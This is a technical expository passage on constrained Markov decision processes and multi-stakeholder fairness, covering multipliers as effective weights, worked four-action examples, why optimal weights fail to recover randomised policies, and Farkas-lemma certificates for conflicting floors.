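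How slopes and multipliers interact in general is an open question. Hall and colleagues raise it for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They simulated households that share a power grid and reduced the capacity of the lines serving three of them. When the controller minimised total cost, its plans left nearly all of the burden with the affected households. When it minimised the largest individual cost, its plans spread the burden across all households, but the hardest-hit household was worse off than under the first objective, and the total cost was 13% higher. The constraints here are physical limits rather than guarantees to parties, but the results show that the objective can strongly affect who bears the burden of a constraint. Hall and colleagues call for a theoretical study of how the objective's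 gradients affect the dual variables.

### Floors for 2,387 people

The most direct use of effective weights so far concerns AI models whose choices affect many people who disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. A list of features describes each option, and a person's utility is linear in the features, with a list of coefficients θₙ for person n. The model has coefficients θ of its own. If α is the difference between the features of the two options, it picks the first with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Person n's welfare is the expected gain in utility compared with tossing a coin:

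Uₙ = E[ (α·θₙ) (σ(α·θ) − ½) ].

Welfare is not linear in the model's coefficients, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. But θₙ does not vary from one decision to the next, so it can come outside the expectation:

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ, where ψ = E[ α (σ(α·θ) − ½) ].

They call ψ the model's impact. It has the same role as the shares of time in a constrained MDP, because everyone's welfare is linear in it. They prove that with finitely many possible decisions, the achievable impacts, including limiting cases, form a polytope. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare subject to floors is therefore also a linear program.

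Their theorem covers any constraints of the form γₙ·ψ ≥ cₙ. It states that there are multipliers ηₙ ≥ 0 for which the constrained solution also maximises

(Σ wₙθₙ + Σ ηₙγₙ) · ψ,

and that ηₙ is zero unless constraint n holds with equality. Only binding constraints tilt the objective. The proof uses linear programming duality, so it does not need Slater's condition. As in a constrained MDP, the maximum is concave in the thresholds, and the multipliers are shadow prices. If the constraint is a floor on person n's own welfare, then γₙ = θₙ and the person's effective weight is wₙ + ηₙ. (Maximising with these weights may still return a different policy, because several can tie.)

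Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the extra weight as positive exactly for people who would fall below their floor without additional protection. This is right if being without protection means that only that person's floor is removed and everyone else's is kept. In the four-action problem with a floor of 5.5 for party 1, party 3 has a multiplier of 0.5. Party 3 would get 8, four times its minimum, if nobody had a floor, so it needs protection only because party 1 has a floor.

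A multiplier adds weight only to person n when, and only when, the constraint concerns that person's own welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a constraint that limits how far the model may go against everyone else's interests to accommodate one person. This is a floor on the average welfare of the others, so its multiplier adds to their weights and lowers that person's weight relative to theirs. Another constraint allows for public spirit, where people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough. If γ is the degree of public spirit, a fraction γ of the multiplier raises everyone's weight in proportion, and the remaining 1 − γ goes to the person concerned. Constraints that require parity between parties can produce negative weights.

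To try this with real preferences, they fitted coefficients to each participant's choices in four datasets. One, Community Alignment, records people's choices between language model responses, and 2,387 of its annotators had made enough comparisons to include. The others cover kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. The food data came from only 19 stakeholders of a food rescue organisation, who made 45 choices each.

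On Community Alignment, maximising the sum of welfare without floors left some annotators with negative welfare, meaning a coin toss would have served them better. So did reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method of training a model on everyone's pooled judgements) and a lottery that lets a randomly chosen person decide. Adding floors eliminated the group of badly harmed annotators. As the common floor rose towards zero, it became binding for more people, more of them ended up close to it, and mean welfare fell somewhat.

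By the theorem, a small increase in a common floor lowers the maximum by the sum of all the multipliers times the increase. The maximum is concave in the floors, so each further increase of the same size lowers it by at least as much as the last.

The multipliers could also be much larger than the original weights. A model that always tosses a coin gives everybody a welfare of zero, which is above any negative floor, so Slater's condition holds and limits the multipliers. If each person can lose up to a tenth of the highest achievable mean welfare, this bound lets the multipliers add up to as much as 10, while the original weights add up to 1. With equal weights, each of the 2,387 annotators would start with about 0.0004, and a multiplier of 0.1 would make one person count about 240 times as much as someone whose floor is slack.

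In another test, Wojtowicz and colleagues capped each person's loss at 5% of the most that person could gain. They measured how including each person in the data changed the welfare of the others, and found that a small set of people with binding floors accounted for almost all of the effect. Leaving out one of these people removes a binding floor and lets the model move back towards the unconstrained optimum, which benefits the rest.

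It is harder to be sure who these people are. The researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate everyone's effects on everyone else, without floors. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for the trolley problems. In the trolley data, the fitted preferences predicted people's other choices correctly only 60% of the time. The finding that a few people account for most of the effect is therefore more credible than any particular list of those people.

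The assumption of linear utility was better supported. Adding squared features improved both the accuracy and log loss of predictions only for kidney allocation. Even there, acting as if utility were linear would have reduced total welfare by only about 1%, and the largest such loss in any of the four datasets was 4%.

### Positive weights and Pareto optimality

A party whose multiplier is zero may still have a positive weight in another sum that the same outcome maximises. In the four-action problem with the original floors, party 3's multiplier is zero. If the operator and the three parties instead have weights of 1, 1, 2.5 and 0.5, each of the four actions scores 14, so every policy maximises the weighted sum, including the constrained solution. Every policy in this problem is therefore Pareto optimal, because helping one party without harming another would raise the sum above 14.

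The last step holds in general, since any outcome that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal. When the achievable set is a polytope, the converse also holds, so every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some sum with strictly positive weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim et al., 2020) proves a result of this kind for piecewise-linear concave utilities.

If the achievable outcomes form a polytope, effective weights give a short proof that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises a weighted sum of the parties' values with positive weights. For a Pareto-optimal outcome V\*, we set each party's floor, including the operator's, to its value in V\* and maximise the unweighted sum of all the values. V\* solves this linear program, because any achievable outcome that met the floors with a higher sum would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Strong duality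 then gives multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 on the floors such that V\* maximises the sum over all achievable outcomes with effective weights 1 + λᵢ, all at least 1.

With infinitely many actions, the achievable set can be curved, and the proof can fail because finite multipliers may not exist. For example, suppose there is one state and one other party, and the decision-maker chooses an angle θ between 0° and 90°. The operator gets cos θ and the party gets sin θ, so the best achievable outcomes form a quarter circle. If the party's floor is b, the operator can get at most √(1 − b²), and the multiplier is b/√(1 − b²). This is 0.75 for a floor of 0.6, about 3 for a floor of 0.95 and about 100 for a floor of 0.99995.

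When the floor is 1, only the 90° action meets the constraint, and no finite multiplier exists. This action is Pareto optimal because every other action is worse for the party, but only weights that give the operator zero select it. The 0° action, at the other end of the curve, is likewise Pareto optimal but selected only when the party's weight is zero.

If weights of zero are allowed, maximizing the weighted sum can yield every Pareto-optimal outcome, as long as the achievable set is closed and convex, but it can also yield some outcomes that are not Pareto optimal. When a party has zero weight, the weighted sum does not change if that party gets less than it could have had without making anyone else worse off.

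We can also treat outcomes like the one at 90° as limits of outcomes with strictly positive weights. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal outcome is such a limit. However, Che and colleagues point out that with three or more parties, some limits of this kind are not Pareto optimal.

They solve this by applying several lists of weights in succession. The first list, which may contain zeros, selects the outcomes with the highest weighted sum. The second selects the best of those by its own weights, and so on until a final list whose weights are all strictly positive. They prove that an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it remains after some such procedure with no more rounds than there are parties. In the quarter-circle problem, the 90° outcome is the only one left after a first round that counts only the other party, so a second round with any positive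 weights changes nothing.

The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), adds a description that needs only one list of weights. The weights are positive hyperreal numbers, some of which are infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every ordinary positive number. At the 90° outcome, if the other party's weight is 1, the operator's would be infinitesimal. The operator's interests would then matter only in a choice between outcomes that are equally good for the other party.

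## Why do the right weights not give back the right policy?

The right weights usually make several policies tie for best, and some of those policies break the floors. Combining all the rewards into one, r₀ + Σ λᵢ\*rᵢ, and running an ordinary MDP solver on the result therefore may not solve the constrained problem, even with the optimal multipliers. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy".

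With the right weights, the constrained optimum is one of the best policies for the combined reward, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the other best policies need not solve the constrained problem. Every MDP with a single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and a standard solver generally returns one. A constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, in which case the deterministic policy the solver returns cannot solve the constrained problem.

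### A two-state example

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the argument for combining rewards "seriously flawed" and demonstrates why, using the two-state example from the earlier discussion of shares of time. Moving right gives the operator 1 and takes 1 from the second party, a step on the right gives each of them 1, and staying on the left gives neither anything.

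Suppose that the discount factor is 0, so that only the first step counts, and that the process starts on the left with probability 3/4. The second party has a floor of 0. If the policy stays left with probability p, the values are

V₀ = ¾(1 − p) + ¼ = 1 − 0.75p

V₁ = −¾(1 − p) + ¼ = −0.5 + 0.75p.

The floor requires p to be at least 2/3, and the operator wants p to be as low as possible, so the optimum is p = 2/3. The operator gets 0.5 and the second party gets 0. Any increase in p takes from the operator exactly what it gives the second party, so the multiplier is 1.

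No weight on the second party makes p = 2/3 the only optimal policy. At a weight of 1, moving right has a combined reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying left, so every policy has the same total, 0.5, and all are optimal. At 0.99, the only optimal policy is always to move, which gives the second party −0.5. At 1.01, the only optimal policy is never to move, which meets the floor but halves the operator's value to 0.25.

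The optimal p also depends on where the process starts. It is 1/3 if the probability of starting on the left is 0.6, and 8/9 if that probability is 0.9. The multiplier is 1 in both cases, so knowing it doesn't help find the right p. An ordinary MDP always has a single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, but this constrained problem does not.

### Ties in the four-action problem

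In the four-action problem, the weights are 1 for the operator and 0.5, 2 and 0 for parties 1, 2 and 3. A, B and C each have a combined reward of 10, and D has 7. A solver that returns a deterministic policy will therefore choose A, B or C. "Always A" gives parties 1 and 2 nothing and breaks their floors. "Always B" breaks the floors of parties 2 and 3, and "always C" breaks party 1's. The only deterministic policy that meets all the floors is "always D", which the solver will never choose.

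More precise weights do not help. If party 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.51, B scores 10.08 and becomes the sole optimum, leaving party 2 with nothing. If it falls to 0.49, A and C tie for best, and every mix of them gives party 1 nothing.

Small weights can have large effects in training too. In an experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal and received a penalty for entering lava. The smallest non-zero penalty weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. The effect was more gradual when the researchers combined "advantages", which measure how each attempt compares with others, instead of raw rewards, so the training method was partly responsible for the sudden drop.

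### Why the optimum is usually inside a face

Without floors, some corner of the polytope of occupancy measures is always optimal, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A floor cuts off part of the polytope, and the best remaining point often lies on the cut, partway along an edge. With two binding floors, it typically lies inside a two-dimensional face, such as the triangle with corners A, B and C. At the optimal weights, the combined reward is the same everywhere on that face, so the weights determine the face but not the point. A slight error in the weights makes only one of the face's corners or edges optimal.

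To find the point, the decision-maker needs the floors again. A policy solves the constrained problem if it maximises the combined reward, meets every floor and gives exactly the minimum to each party with a positive multiplier. In the four-action problem, maximising the combined reward only rules out D. The shares of A, B and C then follow from three equations:

x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, 8x_B = 4 and 4x_C = 1.

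The 4 and the 1 on the right are the floors of parties 1 and 2, which the weights do not contain.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy averages a payoff of zero, including always playing rock. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper, so only the equal mix is safe. Similarly, in the four-action problem, "always A" is a best response to the weights 0.5 and 2, but if the weights were adjusted in response, they would rise for parties 1 and 2, and A would no longer be best.

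### When the weights are enough

The right weights do return the right policy if only one policy maximises the combined reward. This can happen when a floor is extreme. For example, if only party 1 has a floor and it is set at 8, only B meets it, and any weight above 0.5 makes B the sole optimum. Moskovitz and colleagues note the same exception for limits close to the highest or lowest value a policy can produce.

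A curved achievable set can also remove the ties. In the quarter-circle problem, where the operator gets cos θ and the other party gets sin θ, a floor of 0.6 on sin θ has a multiplier of 0.75. The sum cos θ + 0.75 sin θ has a single maximum, at the angle where sin θ = 0.6.

But the right weights give back the right policy only if the curve bulges in the right direction. Ramirez and colleagues use the same functions as costs, minimising cos θ while keeping sin θ below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the solution again has sin θ = 0.6 and a multiplier of 0.75. When that multiplier is used as the weight, the solution has a combined cost of 1.25, the highest on the curve, compared with 1 at 0° and 0.75 at 90°.

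Randomising between 0° and 90° makes the problem convex but brings back the ties. Choosing 90° with probability 0.6 meets the limit on average and lowers the expected cost from 0.8 to 0.4. The multiplier is then 1, and at that weight 0° and 90° have the same combined cost.

Randomisation is not always necessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on an earlier result that deterministic policies are sufficient when states and actions are continuous. Variation in the state can then replace a coin toss. If the four-action problem included an irrelevant meter reading, evenly spread between 0 and 1, the policy could choose A below 0.25, B from 0.25 to 0.75 and C above 0.75. The weights still would not identify this deterministic policy, because A, B and C tie at every reading.

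### How much randomisation is necessary

A bound in Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook guarantees that a problem with n floors has an optimal policy with at most n randomisations in total. A policy that uses m + 1 actions in a state has m randomisations there, and its total is the sum over all states. With 1,000 states and three floors, such an optimal policy therefore acts deterministically in at least 997 states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies the bound to trials that adjust patients' treatment as results come in.

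*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a short proof for problems with a fixed number of steps, and the same counting works with discounting. At a corner of the linear program's feasible region, the number of non-zero shares is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of binding floors. There is one flow equation per state, and every state the policy visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most one extra action per binding floor.

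The mix of A, B and C has two randomisations and two binding floors. If party 1's floor rises to 5.5, party 3's floor binds as well, and the optimal policy uses all four actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound to problems with countably many states.

An equivalent policy can pick one deterministic policy at random from a list at the start and follow it throughout. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result that a list of n + 1 policies is enough, with each differing from the next in just one state.

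Even this small amount of randomness can be hard to defend. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, imagines a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

But restricting the choice to deterministic policies reduces the operator's value from 6 to 1 in the four-action problem, and it makes larger problems much harder to solve. Szepesvári shows why with a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town and earns 1 whenever it leaves home. If it returns home every m steps, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γᵐ). A floor on this total and another on its negative can force it to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A policy meets both floors only if it visits every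 town once before returning home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

McMahan's algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time, but only for a single constraint. With two or more, even finding one deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard, which is an obstacle for problems with several stakeholders.

Randomness is easier to avoid if the policy can keep track of time. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages and a single constraint, some round-robin policy is optimal without randomisation. In the four-action problem, repeating A, B, C, B gives the operator an average of 6 and the other parties 4, 1 and 3, the same as the random mix.

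### Recovering the policy

The most direct remedy is to keep the floors in the linear program and compute the policy from the shares of time. This gives the exact mix, but it requires known transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. That is impractical for a robot with a camera, which has too many possible states to list.

Another option is to adjust the multipliers repeatedly and average the resulting policies. In each round, the decision-maker finds a best response to the current multipliers, then raises the multiplier of any party below its floor and lowers that of any party above it. In the two-state example, suppose each change is 0.4 times the shortfall or surplus. At a multiplier of 0.95, the best response is to move, which leaves the second party 0.5 short, so the multiplier rises to 1.15. The best response is then to stay, which gives the second party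 a surplus of 0.25, so the multiplier falls to 1.05. After another round of staying, it returns to 0.95. The policy stays left in two rounds out of three, so the average policy has p = 2/3, although no single round's policy does.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that with suitable update rules the average policy's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds. But the last policy may be nowhere near the optimum. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit, and within a single run it switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the parameters of the neural networks does not solve this, because the average of two networks' parameters does not generally produce the average of their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing every network instead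 is impractical. (Other methods remove the ties with a small bonus for randomness, or change the updates so that the last policy converges.)

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the multipliers part of the state instead. They train one policy that takes the ordinary state and a list of multipliers as input and gives a best response to any such list. The multipliers keep changing while the policy is in use. The next table shows how this works in the four-action problem if, after every step, each multiplier rises by 0.01 times its party's shortfall or falls by 0.01 times its party's surplus, but never goes below zero.

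| Step | Multipliers of parties 1, 2 and 3 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 2.01, 0.02 | 10.16 | 10.00 | 10.12 | A |
| 2 | 0.54, 2.02, 0 | 10.00 | 10.32 | 10.08 | B |
| 3 | 0.50, 2.03, 0.02 | 10.16 | 10.00 | 10.20 | C |
| 4 | 0.54, 2.00, 0 | 10.00 | 10.32 | 10.00 | B |

After step 4, the multipliers return to their starting values and the cycle repeats. D never scores more than 7.22. The result is the repeating sequence A, B, C, B, which achieves the optimal averages. This order arises without being programmed, because each multiplier tracks how far its party has fallen behind.

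Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, the long-run averages meet every floor with probability 1. The operator's expected average falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size, which is 0.01 in the table. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and observed rewards that are unbiased estimates of each policy's values. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

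They also compared their method with ordinary training that adjusts the policy and the multipliers together. When a multiplier rose past the point where the best response changes, the ordinary method took about 8,000 more rounds to learn the new behaviour, while the policy trained with multipliers as input switched immediately.

The multiplier updates can never stop. If the multipliers were frozen at their step 1 values, the policy would choose A forever. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so a party can go without for a while, as party 2 does in three steps out of four.

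That may be acceptable for a shared resource such as electricity. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), up to 1,000 simulated agents managed demand on a grid with limited capacity, passing multipliers only to their neighbours. Their cost was within 0.2% of a central controller's. Without this exchange, the same trained policies stayed within the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The method assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state.

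### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

Replacing the weighted sum of the parties' rewards with another reward function does not solve the problem in general. In a convex MDP, the goal is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure. Constrained MDPs are a special case. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex MDPs, no stationary reward (one that depends only on the state and action and never changes) has the same set of optimal policies as the original goal.

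Their example is the exploration goal of spreading time as evenly as possible. With one state and two actions, the only optimum is an equal split. A reward that makes the equal split optimal must be the same for both actions, which makes every other split optimal too. Similarly, in the four-action problem, the mix's reward is an average of the rewards for A, B and C, so it can't exceed the highest of the three. No reward function can therefore make the mix the only best policy.

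The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* is still accurate, because a reward that changes from round to round can produce the right policy on average. The moving multipliers in the table supply such a reward.

Weights therefore explain a policy better than they specify one. Given the mix of A, B and C, an observer can work out the weights 1, 0.5, 2 and 0 and confirm that no other policy scores higher under them. But if the operator published only those weights, party 1 could not tell whether to expect 0 or 8, and party 2 could not tell whether to expect 0 or 4. They would also need to know their floors.

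## Whose constraint binds, and who pays for it?

A party's floor binds if its multiplier is positive. The multiplier measures only the operator's loss, but other parties may lose as well. In the four-action problem, the floors for parties 1 and 2 lower the operator's value from 10 to 6 and party 3's from 8 to 3, yet party 3's multiplier is zero.

### Costs to parties above their floors

The simplest way to find out who loses from a floor is to raise it slightly, solve the problem again and compare every party's value before and after. The next table shows the results for the four-action problem, starting from the optimal mix of 25% A, 50% B and 25% C under floors of 4, 1 and 2.

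| Change | Shift in the mix | Operator | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1's floor rises by 1 | 1/8 of the time from A to B | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Party 2's floor rises by 1 | 1/4 of the time from A to C | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Party 3's floor rises by 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Party 3 loses in the first two rows because the extra time for B or C comes out of A, which gives party 3 more than either. Party 3 has 3 and its floor is 2, so it can lose one unit before the floor binds. For the same reason, raising its floor from 2 to 3 makes nobody worse off.

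A shortcut avoids solving the problem again. The multipliers came from requiring A, B and C to have the same combined reward w. With party 3's rewards in place of the operator's, and m₁ and m₂ in place of the multipliers, this requirement becomes w = 8, 8m₁ = w and 4 + 4m₂ = w, so m₁ and m₂ are both 1. Every mix of A, B and C therefore satisfies

V₀ = 10 − 0.5V₁ − 2V₂ and V₃ = 8 − V₁ − V₂.

The coefficients are the losses in the table. With many states, the same method has one equation for each state and action that the optimal policy uses:

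v(s) = rⱼ(s, a) + Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here j is the party whose losses we are measuring, and the first sum runs over the parties with binding floors. The solution mᵢ is the amount party j loses when party i's floor rises by one unit.

The multipliers do not even show whether a party with a slack constraint gains or loses. If C gave party 3 twelve units instead of four, the optimal mix and all three multipliers would stay the same, but one more unit for party 2 would now give party 3 a unit instead of taking one away.

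The effect on a slack party can also depend on how the decision-maker breaks ties. If another action gave the operator 10 and everyone else nothing, the decision-maker could use it in place of half of A. Party 3 would then get 2 instead of 3, and nobody would gain.

In the original problem, the two formulas hold even when the floors are lowered to zero, so they also break down the total welfare loss. Party 1's guarantee of 4 lowers the operator's welfare by 2 and party 3's by 4. Party 2's guarantee of 1 lowers the operator's welfare by 2 and party 3's by 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured losses of this kind when they estimated how including each annotator in the data changed the others' welfare.

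### Following party 1's floor upwards

The next table shows what happens as party 1's floor rises and the other two floors stay at 1 and 2.

| Party 1's floor | Operator | Party 2 | Party 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 64.6% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
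| 6 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Above 6 | no policy | | | | | | |

The losses of 0.5 for the operator and 1 for party 3 hold until the floor b₁ reaches 5. Such a limit is set by the next constraint to bind, which here is party 3's own minimum. Party 3 has 7 − b₁ left, which falls to its minimum of 2 at b₁ = 5. The share of A is 3/4 − b₁/8, which would not reach zero until b₁ = 6.

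Above 5, the operator loses 1 per unit, including an extra 0.5 to keep party 3 from losing a unit. Switching from an equal mix of B and C to D raises party 3 from 2 to 8, lowers the operator from 4 to 1, and leaves parties 1 and 2 unchanged. Making that switch for 1/6 of the time therefore returns one unit to party 3 and takes 0.5 from the operator.

That 0.5 is party 3's new multiplier. Party 2's multiplier also rises by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5, because each extra unit for party 2 would otherwise take a unit from party 3. In general, when a slack floor starts to bind, every other party's multiplier changes by the newly protected party's multiplier times the loss the protected party used to bear per unit guaranteed to that other party. A low multiplier can thus mean that a guarantee requires little sacrifice overall, or that somebody without effective protection bears much of the loss.

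When floors interact like this, the losses from individual floors don't sum to the total loss. With party 1's floor at 5.5, the operator loses 5 from all three floors together. Dropping only party 1's floor would recover 3, only party 2's 2.25, and only party 3's 0.25, for a sum of 5.5. Multiplying each floor by its multiplier gives an even larger total, 1 × 5.5 + 2.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 9, because each multiplier measures the loss from the last unit of the floor, and earlier units caused smaller losses.

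The operator's losses follow a similar pattern as party 3's own floor rises. With the other floors at 4 and 1, the operator loses nothing until party 3's floor passes 3. It then loses 0.5 for each further unit up to a floor of 6, and 1.75 for each unit from 6 to 8, the most party 3 can get.

### Proving that the floors conflict

If party 1's floor is 6.5, no policy meets all three floors, and a short calculation proves it. Every action satisfies

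r₁ + 2r₂ ≤ 8,

since the left side is 0 for A and 8 for B, C and D. A policy's values are averages of these rewards, so V₁ + 2V₂ cannot exceed 8 either. But floors of 6.5 and 1 would require at least 6.5 + 2 = 8.5.

The inequality includes neither party 3's rewards nor the operator's, so the conflict is between parties 1 and 2 alone. Giving up party 3's guarantee would not help, and neither would any sacrifice by the operator. The floors are too high by 0.5 on this scale. Lowering party 1's floor by 0.5 or party 2's by 0.25 makes the floors achievable again.

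Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that a proof of this kind always exists when the floors conflict. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, exactly one of the following is true:

- some policy gives every party at least its floor, or
- there are non-negative weights zᵢ for which Σ zᵢVᵢ < Σ zᵢbᵢ under every policy.

Either some policy meets every floor bᵢ, or there are nonnegative weights zᵢ for which every achievable policy has a weighted sum below Σ zᵢbᵢ. Both cannot be true, because a policy that met every floor would have a weighted sum of at least Σ zᵢbᵢ. One must be true because the achievable set is convex, so if the floors are out of reach, a plane separates them from everything that policies can achieve. The weights are perpendicular to that plane. In the example, they are 1, 2 and 0.

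With many states, checking the weights requires one more number for each state, u(s), such that

u(s) ≥ Σ zᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) u(s) < Σ zᵢbᵢ.

The first line is the dual program's inequality without the operator's reward. In the second line, the resulting upper bound is below what the floors require.

A party with zero weight in one proof can still be in conflict with another party. If party 1's floor is 7.5, the same inequality still shows a conflict with party 2. Every action also satisfies 2r₁ + r₃ ≤ 16, but floors of 7.5 for party 1 and 2 for party 3 would require 2r₁ + r₃ to be at least 17. Party 1 therefore conflicts with party 3 as well, and dropping party 2's floor would not make the other two compatible. If party 1's floor is between 6 and 7, parties 1 and 3 can both be satisfied, and the only conflict is between parties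 1 and 2.

Conflicting floors can also make the multipliers grow indefinitely. With party 1's floor at 6.5, multipliers of 20, 40 and 0 put the upper bound on the operator's value at −4, although no action gives the operator less than 1. Scaling up these multipliers lowers the bound without limit, so an algorithm that keeps raising the multiplier of any party below its floor will never settle. If it uses the same step size for every party, the multipliers of parties 1 and 2 grow in a ratio that approaches 1 to 2. Huge multipliers in this situation are evidence of a conflict, not a sign that the policy values those parties highly.

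Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet their specifications, use the same idea to make software results checkable. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, note that verification tools have themselves contained bugs, so they want each answer to come with a certificate that a user can check independently. They use Farkas' lemma to derive certificates for requirements that set minimum probabilities of reaching given states or minimum long-run average payoffs.

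A certifying tool first solves a linear program to find a policy that meets the requirements. If there is none, it solves a second one to prove that the requirements conflict. Baier and colleagues tested this on models of network protocols and similar systems with up to about 14,700 states. Solving for the certificates took less than two seconds on average for every model, but building the linear programs took up to 72 seconds. Storm, an established verification tool, answered most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds without producing a certificate.

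They also looked for the smallest part of each model that is enough to prove a statement about all policies. In a model of how devices choose network addresses, less than 1% of the states were enough. In a model of philosophers competing for forks, the smallest part their solver found was the whole model. When floors conflict, such a part could show where in the process the conflict arises, while the weights show which stakeholders it is between.

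Later work by Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, covers richer requirements, such as serving every request with a probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01. Baier and colleagues point out that a faster standard algorithm produces the certificate more or less as a by-product when requirements conflict, but needs an additional step when they are compatible. The certificates grow linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of requirements, which could be a problem with many parties.

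### Limits on the gap between parties

Some fairness rules limit the difference between parties instead of guaranteeing each a minimum. A parity constraint on parties 1 and 3 has the form

|V₃ − V₁| ≤ ε,

where a smaller ε is stricter. This is equivalent to two constraints, V₃ − V₁ ≤ ε and V₁ − V₃ ≤ ε. If party 3 is better off and the first one binds with a multiplier γ, the Lagrangian contains the term −γ(V₃ − V₁ − ε). Party 1 then has a weight of +γ and party 3 has a weight of −γ. Harming party 3 counts as progress, even if nobody gains from it.

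A fifth action, E, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose E gives the operator 9 and everyone else nothing, and the only constraint is parity between parties 1 and 3. Without this constraint, the operator would choose A, which gives 10 to the operator, 8 to party 3 and nothing to party 1. As ε falls from 8 to 0, the optimal policy chooses E more often in place of A, until at ε = 0 it always chooses E. Party 3 has then lost 8, the operator has lost 1, and party 1 still has nothing.

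Floors could never produce this result, because A is better than E for the operator and party 3 and no worse for the others, so A scores higher under any non-negative weights. Including the parties in the objective can help, but only if their weights are large enough. If parties 1 and 3 each have a weight between 1/8 and 2 in the objective, the best policy under exact parity is an equal mix of A and B, which gives each of them 4.

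Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied this problem for classifiers that decide who receives something desirable, such as credit. They used a support vector machine, which gives each person a score and draws a straight boundary between positive and negative decisions. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision. A direct limit on the gap between groups is hard to optimise, so they capped the covariance between group membership and score at ε, which is a common substitute.

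The multiplier has the same two-sided effect here. Suppose a fraction q of the n people belong to the group with the higher scores, and the limit binds with a multiplier γ. Raising the score of someone in that group by one unit then adds γ(1 − q)/n to the quantity that the classifier minimises, while the same increase for someone in the other group subtracts γq/n. But a change in score affects people's welfare only if it moves someone across the boundary.

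This multiplier measures only the effect on the classifier's own loss, so Hu and Chen had to trace people's outcomes separately. They used another set of multipliers, one for each person, which show whether the classifier places that person clearly on the right side of the boundary, near it or on the wrong side. As ε changes, these multipliers change linearly between breakpoints, and every decision stays the same until the next breakpoint. So even when the limit's multiplier is positive, a stricter limit can raise the classifier's loss without changing anyone's outcome. Tracing the per-person multipliers over the whole range of ε takes about as much computation as training a single classifier with standard software.

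At some breakpoints, tightening the limit takes a positive decision away from someone in one group, gives none to anyone else, and raises the classifier's loss. A series of such changes can leave both groups worse off. From this, Hu and Chen prove that always preferring the stricter limit violates the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that everybody prefers.

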